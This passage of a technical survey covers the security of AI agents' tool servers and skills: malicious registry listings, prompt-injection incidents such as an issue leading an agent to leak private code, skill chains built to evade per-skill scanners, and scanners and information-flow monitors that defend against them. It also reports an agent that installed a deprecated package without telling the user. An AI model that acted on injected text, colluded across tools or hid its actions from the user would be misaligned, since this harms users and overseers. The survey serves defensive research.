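A catalogue could look for such combinations, but most seem to do little checking at all. In October, the security vendor OX Security examined 15,465 servers in five registries and found no review before publication. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), which the company contributed to The Hacker News, notes that Google already ran an automatic malware check on Android apps in 2012. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk Insights for Security Leaders* reports that nine of eleven marketplaces accepted a server that the company calls malicious, while GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

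OX sells security products, so it has an interest in describing the catalogues as unguarded. But another firm, Island, found more than 600 listings for one malware campaign on public AI registries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026). Some of these registries copied the attacker's page, including the download link.

Most of OX's measurements concern where the servers run. The 15,465 entries led to 5,095 different hostnames, of which 15.6% pointed to machines outside the United States and 0.45% to consumer tunnelling services, which people use to make a program on their own computer reachable from the internet. These figures may matter to a company with rules about where its data can go, but they are little help in judging combinations, because a backup server in Virginia completes the path from the notes as well as one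 abroad.

The expired domains are more relevant. Six hostnames were on domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A person who bought all six, for at most $72 a year, would receive requests from every agent still configured to use them. Servers that users had chosen from separate publishers would then have one owner. OX doesn't report that anyone has done this, but a review at the time of listing could not prevent it. A review of the published code also can't establish what a remote server does, because the operator can run different code.

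Catalogues could run existing scanners on their listings, but the results would be hard to use. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, and fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were correct.

Some installations also bypass the catalogues. The research team Glow Labs studied coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned tool server. In 98% of them, the agent seemed to have recalled the server's name from its training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user. The 98% applies only to sessions with an abandoned server, so it doesn't show how often agents choose servers this way in general.

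### Incidents with separately acceptable tools

In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak through GitHub's official tool server. An attacker posted an issue (a bug report or request) in a public code repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the attacker's text led the agent to read the user's private repositories and publish details from them in a public pull request. Reading issues, reading private code and proposing changes are normal functions of a GitHub tool. This case was opportunistic because the attacker exploited software that wasn't malicious.

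All the tools in that attack belonged to one server, so it wasn't a harmful combination of servers. An inspector could have found the path by tracing how data could move between that server's tools. Similarly, one of Zhao, Hou and colleagues' ten chains used a Microsoft 365 server to read a hostile email, list older messages and send them out. It succeeded in three of ten trials.

The flaws in Anthropic's official Git server are closer to the problem of combinations. Git is the program that developers use to track versions of their code. In versions of the server from before December 8, 2025, the security firm Cyata found three flaws that an attacker could trigger with text that the agent reads, such as a project's README file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* describes how one of them worked together with a filesystem server:

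1. The Git server did not check which directory it was working in, so the attacker's text could make the agent create a repository almost anywhere on the machine.
2. A filesystem server, which can write files, let the agent add content to that repository.
3. Git repositories can contain settings that name commands for Git to run, so control of the repository's files could lead to the attacker's code running on the machine.

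This is also an opportunistic case. The code execution needed both servers, and the filesystem server worked as intended. But the Git server was defective on its own, and an attacker could use it to delete files or load any file into the model's context with no other server connected. A careful inspection of the Git server alone could therefore have found the missing checks, though not every attack they allowed. Anthropic released fixes in December 2025. Cyata advised users to update and to review how they combine servers, particularly Git and filesystem access.

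Researchers found both incidents by looking for attacks, and neither report describes a victim. Neither incident was an accidental leak, but that is weak evidence about how common accidental leaks are. An accidental leak has no attacker to trace and no flaw to fix, so a security firm has little reason to publish it, and the user may never notice.

### Campaigns by one operator

To confirm a coordinated case, an investigator would have to show that one party controlled several servers, that the harm required more than one of them, and that an agent had used them together. A brief search of research papers and news reports found no such case, but it did find operators who published many components, each harmful alone.

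FakeGit is the largest of these campaigns. Island found about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub, more than 800 of which posed as agent skills or MCP servers. Each one delivers a program called SmartLoader, which installs software that steals passwords and active login sessions. A single operator spread the repositories over about 6,600 accounts, but they do not depend on each other, because one download is enough to infect a machine.

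*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found more division of labour among agent skills. The study examined 98,380 skills from two registries, used a sandbox to run the 4,287 that looked suspicious, and confirmed 157 as malicious. One publisher was responsible for 85 of these. Like the FakeGit repositories, the 85 are copies of one attack, each posing as a different brand's product.

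Another publisher offered two skills named Stealth Ghosting and Stealth Ops. One removed traces and sent out evidence, while the other hid running programs and kept secret logs. Liu and colleagues describe the two as complementary, which makes them the published example closest to a coordinated set. But each skill was malicious on its own, and the researchers don't report anyone running them together.

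These studies could not have found a coordinated set made of harmless parts, so they don't show that no such sets exist. Liu and colleagues first discarded the 94,093 skills that showed no suspicious pattern. Those might have included one skill that reads notes, one that saves text and one that uploads a folder. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills and state that judging each skill in isolation leaves open attacks that span several skills. Zhao, Hou and colleagues looked at combinations but assumed that every server was honest. On Android, researchers did not discover that the MoPlus apps coordinated until they had built a tool to search for groups.

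Coordinated sets may also really be rare, because splitting an attack between servers takes extra work and the attack fails if the user installs only some of them. An attacker would accept these drawbacks to get past an inspector, which is why Soundcomber divided permissions between two apps. While catalogues accept openly malicious servers, attackers gain little from splitting an attack. Better per-server scanning could change that, so the low number of cases today is a poor guide to the number after catalogues start checking.

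It may also become easier to get all the colluding servers onto one machine. When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart MCP server, both recommended the same malicious repository as their top choice. An operator who can influence what agents recommend might be able to steer one user to several related servers, though nobody has demonstrated this.

### Signs of common control

An investigator who suspects coordination can start by looking for evidence that one operator runs the servers. Every sign of this has an innocent explanation, but some details make that explanation less likely.

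| Sign | Innocent explanation | Detail that strengthens the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Same publisher account | A company or hobbyist publishes many useful servers | The publisher uses several accounts that pose as unrelated people |
| Same endpoint | Unrelated developers use the same hosting or analytics service | The address is a private domain with no other known use |
| Similar code | Developers started from the same template, library or AI-written draft | The copies share an unusual hidden instruction |
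| Close release dates | A new protocol version led many developers to publish updates | New accounts published everything within days of registering the domain |

Endpoints are probably the best of these signs, because an operator stealing data needs somewhere to receive it. Etteib and colleagues call shared infrastructure the most reliable signal at scale. They found five clusters, totaling 19 skills, in which seemingly independent authors used the same live domain. They excluded placeholder addresses such as example.com, which appear in many tutorials. The three skills in one cluster posed as finance tools and stole keys.

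A shared domain can still mislead, because one party may receive the data even though the publishers are not working together. A library may send data to its owner without the knowledge of the developers who included it, as in the intra-library collusion that Taylor and colleagues described. A developer may also copy a malicious skill without noticing the address inside it.

OX's survey found about three listed servers per hostname. Grouping servers by hostname to identify common control would therefore put many of them together, though some are presumably duplicate listings of one server or belong to different customers of one hosting company.

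Accounts are easier to fake. FakeGit used nearly as many accounts as repositories, so grouping the repositories by account would have linked very few of them. Fake accounts can also make a server look like the work of several people. According to The Hacker News' *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer* (2026), attackers copied a tool server for the Oura health-tracking ring, added their malware, and listed other accounts as contributors before submitting it to MCP Market. Straiker, the security firm that reported the attack, named five of these accounts as fake.

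One of the five names also belongs to the GitHub account that maintains Awesome MCP Servers, the list from which Zhao, Hou and colleagues took 266 servers. The attackers most likely used a well-known developer's name, since Git accepts any name and email address for the author of a change. If so, an investigator who treated every listed contributor as part of the operation would have accused a bystander.

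Similar code is strong evidence only if outsiders would be unlikely to produce it. The 85 brand-impersonating skills had 26 identical lines, including a promise that credentials are "never transmitted". Liu and colleagues also describe a family of skills from three publishers as an organised group because they use the same npm packages and infrastructure. That evidence is weaker because unrelated developers can install the same package from npm, a public registry. It would be stronger if the skills also sent data to an address that only one party could read.

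Release timing is best used alongside other signs that tools share an operator. Between July 26 and August 1, 2026, someone uploaded 77 fake code editor extensions to the Open VSX marketplace under the names of real developer tools. The Hacker News' *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (2026) reports that the extensions had similar code and all sent data to one domain, registered 11 days before the first upload. Together, these facts make separate operators very unlikely. The dates alone would not have been enough to show this. The current MCP revision is dated July 28, so a search for tool servers released that week would probably have found many honest developers updating their software.

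Nineteen of the fake extensions also collected the names of up to 60 other extensions installed in the editor. These names show which extensions people use together, which would be useful to an operator planning a coordinated set. But each fake extension was harmful on its own, so this is not evidence of such a set.

Signs of common control could also make it practical to search for coordinated sets. Testing every triple among 15,465 servers would take about 616 billion tests, but the five clusters that Etteib and colleagues found contain only 25 triples and 30 pairs. A registry could group its servers by private endpoints and unusual code, then check whether data can pass from a source to a sink within each group. This would miss operators who keep their infrastructure separate and every opportunistic or accidental case. It could therefore help a registry find dishonest publishers, but a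 user could not rely on it to determine whether an installed set is safe.

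## Tests of scanners that examine a set of components before installation

Finding the harmful combinations that a search for common control would miss requires examining the components that a particular agent will have. A set-level scanner does this in much the same order as the Prolog filter for phone apps. It first extracts what each component reads, writes and sends. It then links outputs to the inputs that could receive them, searches for paths from a source to a sink, and judges whether each path is harmful.

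Mistakes in the early steps limit what the later steps can do. If the scanner misses that the file server in the notes example writes to a folder, it cannot find the path from the notes to the upload address, however well it searches. Unnecessary links add extra paths that somebody has to judge.

### Extracting what each component does

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a tool that lists a server's capabilities, such as reading files, running commands and opening network connections. The tool can use static analysis, which searches the server's code and tool descriptions for text that suggests these capabilities, such as the Python command that starts another program, without running the server. It can also use dynamic analysis, which starts the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile test inputs, and records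 what the server does to files, programs and the network.

The researchers tried both static and dynamic analysis on nine servers from a public collection of deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis found capabilities in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it cannot yet analyze JavaScript. Dynamic analysis found capabilities in all nine. It also added evidence on the Python servers, raising the risk score of one from 29.0 to 48.5 out of 100.

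A gap like the one for JavaScript can make a set-level verdict wrong without any warning. A server with an empty list of capabilities looks the same as a harmless calculator, so the scanner will pass a set it has not really examined. An analyst can avoid this by recording such a server as unknown and assuming it can do anything, but this produces more false alarms.

The perfect score for dynamic analysis is weaker evidence than it seems. The test included no harmless servers, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from a misleading name to outdated packages. The tool may have recorded something that all five do when they start, rather than what makes each one dangerous. Running a server also reveals only the behaviour that the test inputs trigger.

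A list of capabilities shows that a server can read files and open connections, but not whether data from those files reaches those connections. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, traced such flows inside single servers. Their tool, MCP-BiFlow, first has to find the code that runs for each server tool, which is difficult because developers connect tools to code in many ways. Of 100 JavaScript and TypeScript projects the researchers examined, 44 sent every tool call to a general handler that chose what to run. MCP-BiFlow then applies taint tracking in two directions, from the inputs of a call to sensitive operations such as running a command, and from outside content to the result the server returns.

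MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while four other analysers each found between 1 and 11. This is good evidence that software can extract data flows from a server's code. But MCP-BiFlow detects flaws, and the servers in the notes example have none. A scanner that examines a set of servers would also need a record of their ordinary behaviour, such as a file tool saving the text it receives.

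Existing analysers flag very different numbers of servers in the same collection. *ToFu* (2026) ran several of them on 273 servers. Cisco's scanner flagged 46, the code analyser CodeQL flagged 95, and an audit by Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119. This variation means that a set-level scanner's results could depend heavily on which analyser supplies its facts. The counts do not show which analyser is right, because the analysers look for different faults.

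### Linking outputs to inputs

The quickest kind of check doesn't use links between components. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) describes one that runs whenever a user adds an agent skill. Software labels each skill's capabilities by matching patterns in its text, pools the labels of all installed skills, and reports whether the new skill completes one of ten forbidden combinations. With a collection of 1,520 skills, this took less than a millisecond per installation. If the labels are right, the check finds every combination on its list. But like the trifecta checklist, it can flag components that have no way to pass data to each other, because it uses only the capabilities present.

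Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, require evidence that data can pass between two skills. Their scanner, KnotScryer, links an output of one skill to an input of another only if all of these conditions hold:

- The input accepts that type of data. Text can go into a text input, for example, and so can a web address.
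- The agent can see the output, because the skill returns it or saves it in the workspace. Data that a skill keeps to itself does not count.
- The agent can supply the input, for example as text, as part of a command or as a file in the workspace.
- The text or code of the two skills contains evidence that the agent can see the output and supply the input.

In the notes example, the text of a note would link to `write_file`, because the agent sees the note and writes the tool's input. The saved file would link to the backup tool, which takes no inputs but reads a folder the agent can write to.

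Many skills return text and many accept it, so KnotScryer keeps only a limited number of links from each output, prioritizing inputs that lead to dangerous operations. This keeps the search manageable, but it could drop a link to an innocuous intermediary like the file server.

The search then follows several policies. To detect data theft, it starts at every output that contains private data and follows the links onward. It abandons a path if a skill removes the sensitive parts or the user explicitly authorises the transfer, and reports any path that reaches an unauthorised network operation. The other policies cover outside content that gains influence over the agent, narrow capabilities that together allow someone to run code, and risky changes to stored data.

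### Judging the paths

The search may report paths that no agent would follow. KnotScryer therefore replays each path with a marker in place of the data to check that the marker arrives. A language model then judges whether a plausible user task would connect the skills in that order.

Li, Fu and colleagues ran the scanner on 13,598 skills that the marketplace ClawHub had labelled clean, which form about 92 million pairs. The scanner reported 612 dangerous chains. In one, the first skill reads issues on the code-hosting service GitLab and the second installs and runs software projects. An attacker who posts instructions in a public issue can get the agent to run a project the attacker chose. This case is opportunistic because the developers of both skills are honest.

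The researchers then used the chains to attack an agent under nine combinations of agent framework and language model. On average, 79.2% of the chains worked. With GLM-5.1, 85.6% worked, compared with 16.5% of the chains found by a simpler scanner that matched labels and 18.2% of those found by one that used only the graph. The strict conditions and the judging step therefore remove many false alarms. The test can't measure what share of exploitable chains the scanner misses, because nobody knows how many the collection contains.

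A second per-skill scanner labelled every skill safe in only 13.7% of these chains. In the rest, there was at least one skill it did not label safe, but that doesn't mean it detected the danger in the chain.

Test sets with known answers let researchers measure misses as well as false alarms. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that first uses fixed rules to link skills through shared files, shared settings and instructions that call another skill by name. A language model then proposes further links, such as data that passes only through the agent's context, and a validation step checks each finding against the skills' text and code. On 1,325 sets of skills from SCR-Bench, the benchmark on which Xie and colleagues measured harm from pairs of individually harmless skills, the scanner caught 99.6% of the harmful sets, and 98.7% of its alarms were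 correct.

The researchers also tested how much each stage contributes, averaging over five runs:

| Stages | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 54.7% | 0% |
| Fixed rules and links from the language model | 99.2% | 7.0% |
| Both, followed by validation | 95.4% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules never raised a false alarm but missed almost half of the harmful sets. A scanner for agents therefore seems to need a language model to find the links that the agent's model will later create. Validation then removed about two thirds of the false alarms but also discarded some correct findings.

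On 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, the same scanner reported two dangerous combinations, and the researchers confirmed both with working attacks. One paired a skill that retrieves conversation history with one that sends Slack messages. KnotScryer's collection has about 73 times as many pairs, so the same rate would have given about 150 findings there instead of 612. But two findings are too few for a reliable rate, and the scanners apply different rules, so it remains unclear how common such combinations are.

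People may still have to judge many of a scanner's findings themselves. MCP-BiFlow produced 549 groups of candidate flows from 15,452 server repositories, and Hou and colleagues confirmed 118 after a manual review. They often rejected a group because outside input did not really control the target of a request. They applied a strict standard because they intended to report the flaws to developers, so the share they rejected is not a false-alarm rate. The figures do give some idea of the work involved, though all of these flows were inside single servers, where no language model decides whether the data moves on.

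### ChainGuard

In *ColluSkill*, Zeng, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately coordinated chains, unlike KnotScryer's, which nobody had planned. They built 200 chains of three skills each, designed so that every skill would pass a scanner that checks skills one at a time. When they ran the chains in three coding agents with three language models, 58.5% to 92.5% of the chains worked as designed, depending on the agent and the model. They also built ChainGuard, a scanner that examines a set of skills together, to catch such chains before installation.

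ChainGuard runs each time the user wants to install a skill, called the candidate:

1. It extracts the name, description, instructions, inputs, outputs, tools, permissions and trigger conditions of the candidate and of every skill already installed.
2. It looks for anything that one skill produces and another can use, such as a file, a setting or a piece of the agent's context. It also looks for events in one skill that can activate another. It does this in both directions, because the candidate may supply data to an installed skill or receive data from one.
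3. It assembles these links into paths and keeps only the paths that include the candidate. Two risky skills that are already installed can't cause an alarm about an unrelated new one.
4. It flags the candidate if the skill is harmful alone, if its links to installed skills make a harmful action possible, or if it supplies one part of a harmful capability that several skills share between them.

Suppose the three servers in the notes example are skills, and the user installs the notes skill first, the backup skill second and the file skill last. After the first two installations, there is no path for a note to leave the machine. When the file skill is the candidate, ChainGuard should find that it can receive text from the notes skill and that it writes to a folder the backup skill can read. A scanner that looked only at where the candidate's output goes would find only the second link, so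 it would detect no private data on the path. The order of installation doesn't matter much, because whichever skill comes last completes the path.

Because of step 3, however, if a user adopts ChainGuard after installing all three skills, it will not report the path between them when it checks later candidates. To detect that path, the user would have to treat each installed skill as a candidate once.

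The researchers compared ChainGuard with six scanners that examine skills one at a time. They counted a chain as caught if a scanner flagged any of its skills, so the table shows how often every skill in a chain passed.

| Scanner | SCR-Bench cases that passed | Chains built to pass scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 49.5% | 100% |
| SkillFortify | 64.9% | 100% |
| Auditor | 13.7% | 91.5% |
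| SlowMist | 33.2% | 93.5% |
| Vetter | 39.4% | 92.0% |
| SkillSpector | 8.0% | 99.0% |
| Average of the six | 34.8% | 96.0% |
| ChainGuard | 1.1% | 22.5% |

Zeng and colleagues also ran ChainGuard without information about the installed skills, to test whether its advantage came from examining the set or from better judgement of single skills. The number of chains that passed, out of 200, rose from 45 with this information to 138 (69.0%) without it, so the set-level analysis caught 93 more chains. It hardly affected ordinary use, since the share of benign workflows that passed fell only from 99.7% to 99.5%. The researchers do not report how many benign workflows they tried, so it is hard to tell how precise these two figures are.

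SkillSpector's result on SCR-Bench is odd for a scanner that examines skills one at a time, because the benchmark's skills are supposed to look harmless alone. Either the skills contain suspicious details, or SkillSpector flags a large share of all the skills it scans. The published results don't show which, because they include pass rates for benign workflows only for ChainGuard.

ChainGuard and the scanner by Gandhi and colleagues each caught about 99% of the harmful SCR-Bench cases it was given. But ChainGuard's miss rate was about twenty times as high on chains designed to escape detection. A near-perfect score on SCR-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a scanner can catch deliberate collusion.

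The 200 chains were designed in response to per-skill scanners, and Zeng and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows how ChainGuard works. Such an attacker could try sets of skills against it until one passed, so the miss rate would probably be higher than 22.5%. Gandhi and colleagues looked for a public release of ChainGuard or the attack chains and found neither, so outsiders would have trouble checking this. Gandhi and colleagues also could not test their own scanner on the chains.

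### How many alarms would be true

A false-alarm rate of 0.5% sounds low, but harmful chains may be much rarer than that. Let $p$ be the share of workflows that contain a harmful chain, $d$ the share of harmful chains that the scanner catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

ChainGuard detects 77.5% of workflows that contain a harmful chain and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Suppose one workflow in 10,000 contains a harmful chain. Among 10,000 workflows, the scanner will on average catch 0.775 harmful ones and flag about 50 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so about 1.5% of its alarms will be correct.

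Nobody has measured $p$, and the answer depends strongly on it:

| Workflows with a harmful chain | True alarms per 10,000 workflows | False alarms per 10,000 workflows | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 77.5 | 49.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.75 | 50 | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.775 | 50 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0775 | 50 | 0.15% |

When a scanner has a higher false-alarm rate, a smaller share of its alarms are true. In Gandhi and colleagues' test of separate stages, one version caught 95.4% of the harmful sets, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. If one chain in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.4% of that version's alarms would be true.

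For half of ChainGuard's alarms to be true at that frequency, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 13,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take a test of about 39,000 benign workflows with no false alarms, by the standard rule of thumb that if no false alarms occur in $n$ trials, the rate is below $3/n$ at that confidence level.

These figures are less discouraging for a user than for a registry. A user would see about one false alarm per 200 workflows and could then read the path and perhaps leave out one skill. A registry that expelled a publisher after every alarm would nearly always punish an innocent one. It could still use alarms to choose which publishers to investigate, since an alarm raises the probability of a harmful chain from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 66.

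The calculation also depends on what counts as harmful. Deliberate collusion may well be as rare as 1 in 10,000, but combinations that an outsider could exploit are much more common, so the result is different for a scanner that reports those.

### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis, a method for finding exploitable combinations of tools. The program builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. It records how trustworthy each tool's content is, how sensitive its data is, and whether the tool could send data out. It then scores the sequences that could lead to a security violation. One search of the whole set covers every possible combination of tools, as with the closure in the rule model, although the company argues that an analyst must consider each combination.

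Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two kinds of toxic flow:

- A data leak flow needs the lethal trifecta of untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out.
- A destructive flow needs a tool that takes in untrusted content and one that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money.

One tool can fill several of these roles, so the method also covers single servers that are dangerous on their own, like the GitHub server that Invariant Labs had attacked two months earlier.

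By Zhao, Hou and colleagues' counts, a random set of 30 published servers would usually supply the whole trifecta, so a scanner that reported every such set would warn most people with that many servers. The warnings would be correct, because an attacker might be able to exploit those sets. But a warning that nearly everyone receives does not help a user decide which server to remove, so the scanner's usefulness depends largely on how well it ranks the flows.

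The definitions also miss accidental and coordinated leaks that involve no untrusted content, such as the one in the notes example. The scanner separately warns when a tool description refers to another server's tool or gives the agent instructions, and these warnings might catch a careless operator.

Snyk now distributes the program as *Agent Scan*. It finds the tool servers and skills installed for common agents, such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, and retrieves the tool descriptions. It analyses them partly on the user's machine and partly on Snyk's servers, to which it sends the tools' names and descriptions. It has to start each local server to read the descriptions, so a hostile server can run its code before the user sees the scan results. The program asks for consent before each start, and Snyk recommends scanning untrusted servers in an isolated environment.

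Agent Scan is easier to try than ChainGuard and works directly on tool servers, but there is much less evidence of its accuracy. Neither the original announcement nor the documentation gives a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for toxic flows. Zeng and colleagues describe Agent Scan but did not include it among the six scanners they tested, and Gandhi and colleagues did not test it either. The announcement uses the GitHub attack as an example of what the method can detect, but that was a known attack by the company's own researchers.

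Comparisons of features can't replace such a test. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) compares security tools for MCP and concludes that existing tools examine threats in isolation and cannot detect attacks that combine harmless tools. That conclusion is too broad, because the Invariant Labs scanner, which it lists as MCP-Scan, has a warning for exactly that kind of attack. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) judged from the design of 13 defences which of 49 attacks each could address. They credited only two with covering collusion between agents, and MCP-Scan was not one of them. They did not measure whether any of the defences works.

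### Why a verdict expires

A scanner's verdict on a set of servers applies only to that set. Users need a new verdict each time they add a server, though in the rule model removing a server can't make a safe set unsafe. Because users install different sets, a catalogue can't publish a single verdict of this kind next to a server's name.

Servers also change after a user has approved them, some by design. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the "rug pull", in which a tool passes a review of its description and declared interface and misbehaves only once people trust it.

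Honest servers change too, sometimes without their users or developers noticing. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports measurements from the lab of the network security company Corelight. An administrator's workstation was set to run one exact release of a tool server. Over five weeks, the server's version number stayed the same, but it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the packages of other people's code that it needs. Twenty-three of its 69 packages changed version, including the MCP development kit and the package that handles encryption.

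The cause was the program that started the server. It fetched the exact release the administrator had chosen but ignored the project's list of exact package versions. Each time it rebuilt the server's environment, it downloaded the current versions instead. Corelight also examined 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and 23 of them had recommended installation methods that could bring in new code in a similar way. The sample was small, and Corelight did not report that any of the changes was malicious. But in June 2026 self-spreading malware infected MCP-themed packages in Python's main public registry, so an attacker could realistically use this route.

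A new version of a dependency can change what a server does without changing its tool descriptions. A scanner that compares descriptions would miss this change. Agent Scan's predecessor made such a comparison, warning users if a description differed from the one in the previous scan.

Freezing a server's code prevents its packages from changing between starts. Corelight installed five servers once, from lists of exact package versions, and switched off their update checks. In 457 starts over the next two weeks, each server had the same packages as on the day of installation. But frozen code also misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions that the usual method would have fetched that day.

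A host could combine freezing with scheduled updates and rescan the set after each one. Most updates will not affect what a server reads, writes or sends, so the host could repeat the extraction for the updated server and skip the search for new paths if its capabilities and data flows are unchanged. Agent Scan can already run in the background at regular intervals, though daily scans would still leave time for a leak.

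A verdict can become outdated even if no component changes, because some scanners also predict what the agent will do. Only about 46% of KnotScryer's chains worked in all three agent frameworks, and about the same share worked with all three language models. If a scanner ruled out a path because the current model would not follow it, the user needs to run the scan again after switching models.

Freezing also works only for servers that run on the user's machine. The host can detect a change in a remote server's behavior only from the calls the server receives and the results it returns.

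## Tests of monitors that watch data move between servers

Every tool call passes through the host, so a monitor there can still catch a leak that a scanner missed. The monitor can record the user's request, the tool descriptions, and each call's server, tool, inputs, result and time. It can then put calls to different servers in order and compare what one server returned with what another received.

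Each server has only its own part of this record. In the notes example, the notes server receives the query "house sale" and returns a note. The file server receives a name and some text, with no indication that the text came from private notes. The backup server receives an empty call and finds a file in its folder. Even if all three kept perfect logs, no single log would show that a private note had left the machine.

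A monitor at the host loses its advantage if it judges each call separately. Hu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that if the steps of an attack look exactly like ordinary traffic, no monitor that judges each step alone can flag them more often than it flags ordinary traffic.

### Following the note

With taint tracking, the host can connect the steps in the notes example:

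1. The notes server returns the note, and the host labels it "private, readable only by the user". The label depends on which server returned the text, not on what the text says.
2. The model reads the note and outputs a call to `write_file`. The host can't tell which parts of the context the model used, so it gives the call the labels of everything in the context. The call is now private.
3. The file server saves the text, and the host moves the label to the shared folder. To do this, the host needs a record that `write_file` writes to that folder and `run_backup` reads from it.
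4. The model calls `run_backup`. The folder is private and the tool uploads its contents to an address that other people can read, so the host blocks the call or asks the user.

The host can now ask a useful question, such as whether to send the note about the house sale to this remote address.

Step 3 is easy to leave out. A monitor that checked only the inputs of each call would find nothing private in `run_backup`, because that call has no inputs. A set-level scanner extracts the missing facts about the folder before installation, so the host could reuse the scanner's results here.

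### Labels that disappear and labels that spread

A simpler monitor could search outgoing calls for text that an earlier tool returned, as Li and colleagues did with canaries in *MCPHunt*. But if a note gives the lowest acceptable offer as £410,000 and the model writes "a bit over four hundred thousand", an exact search finds nothing. The search would also miss a summary or an encoded copy.

Searching for similar meaning instead of identical text helps only partly. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), similarity scores fail on short or restructured outputs, and pattern detectors miss information that the model has derived from a record. The paper's method gives the protected records and the proposed output to a language model, which answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". That checker could connect the rounded price with the note, but it can make mistakes, so it lacks the guarantee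 of a fixed rule.

The rule in step 2 avoids this problem because the label doesn't depend on the wording. But the rule also labels a lot of harmless output as private, which researchers call label creep. For example, once the agent has read one private note, a question about tomorrow's weather counts as private too.

The label spreads quickly. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls and one of them, at a random position, returns private data. That call and all later ones carry the label, so an average of 10.5 calls are labeled. If four of the 20 calls return private data, the first comes at about the fourth position on average, so about 17 calls carry the label.

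*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of tasks divided among 5 to 20 agents to test whether a better arrangement of agents would reduce label creep. Fewer calls carried the sensitive label when more agents shared the work, because each agent had its own context. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents also helped. But the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents, and some label creep remained even when every pair of agents that needed to exchange data had a direct connection. The simulation used no language model and counted labelled calls, not failed tasks, so it doesn't show how much useful work a real host would lose.

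*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs the model actually used and keeps only their labels. With an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the label creep, with a miss rate of 3.9% per episode. A rule against untrusted data still blocked all 34 attack calls, though a sample that small can't rule out a true failure rate of about 8%. This is a good trade-off for a host that wants to prevent accidents, but an attacker who can try many wordings might find ones that lose their labels.

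A host can avoid relying on such an estimate by generating the output twice. It first finds the messages that seem to have influenced the model's response, then generates a new response from those messages alone. The new response can't contain text that the model didn't receive the second time, so the host can drop that text's label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats deciding which parts of the context to label separately as an unsolved problem, since a model may combine information from several sources.

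### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES that enforces rules about labels. Each label has two parts. One records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read a note and Ben, Carol and Dev may read a survey, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both:

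$$\{A, B, C\} \cap \{B, C, D\} = \{B, C\}.$$

Before each tool call, ordinary code applies one or both of these rules, depending on the tool:

- **Trusted action.** A call with real consequences may go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence it.
- **Permitted flow.** A call may send data only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

The first rule mainly defends against instructions hidden in web pages and emails. The second matters more for harmful combinations of servers, because it checks the destination regardless of why the model made the call.

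A host that enforces only one of the two rules may therefore miss the leak. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let a tool send data out if the call satisfies either rule. They reason that when only trusted data has influenced a call, the user probably wants the data sent. But if the host trusts the user's own notes, the upload in the notes example satisfies the trusted action rule and goes ahead. To stop accidental and coordinated leaks, the host has to require permitted flow for every upload.

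FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues assume the same of the tools' code. In the coordinated case, the operator writes both the descriptions and the code. If the backup tool's description suggested running it after each new file, that suggestion would count as trusted text. The permitted flow policy would still stop the upload, as long as the host doesn't rely on the servers for data labels and destinations. A hostile notes server could label a private note as public, and a hostile backup server could declare a false destination.

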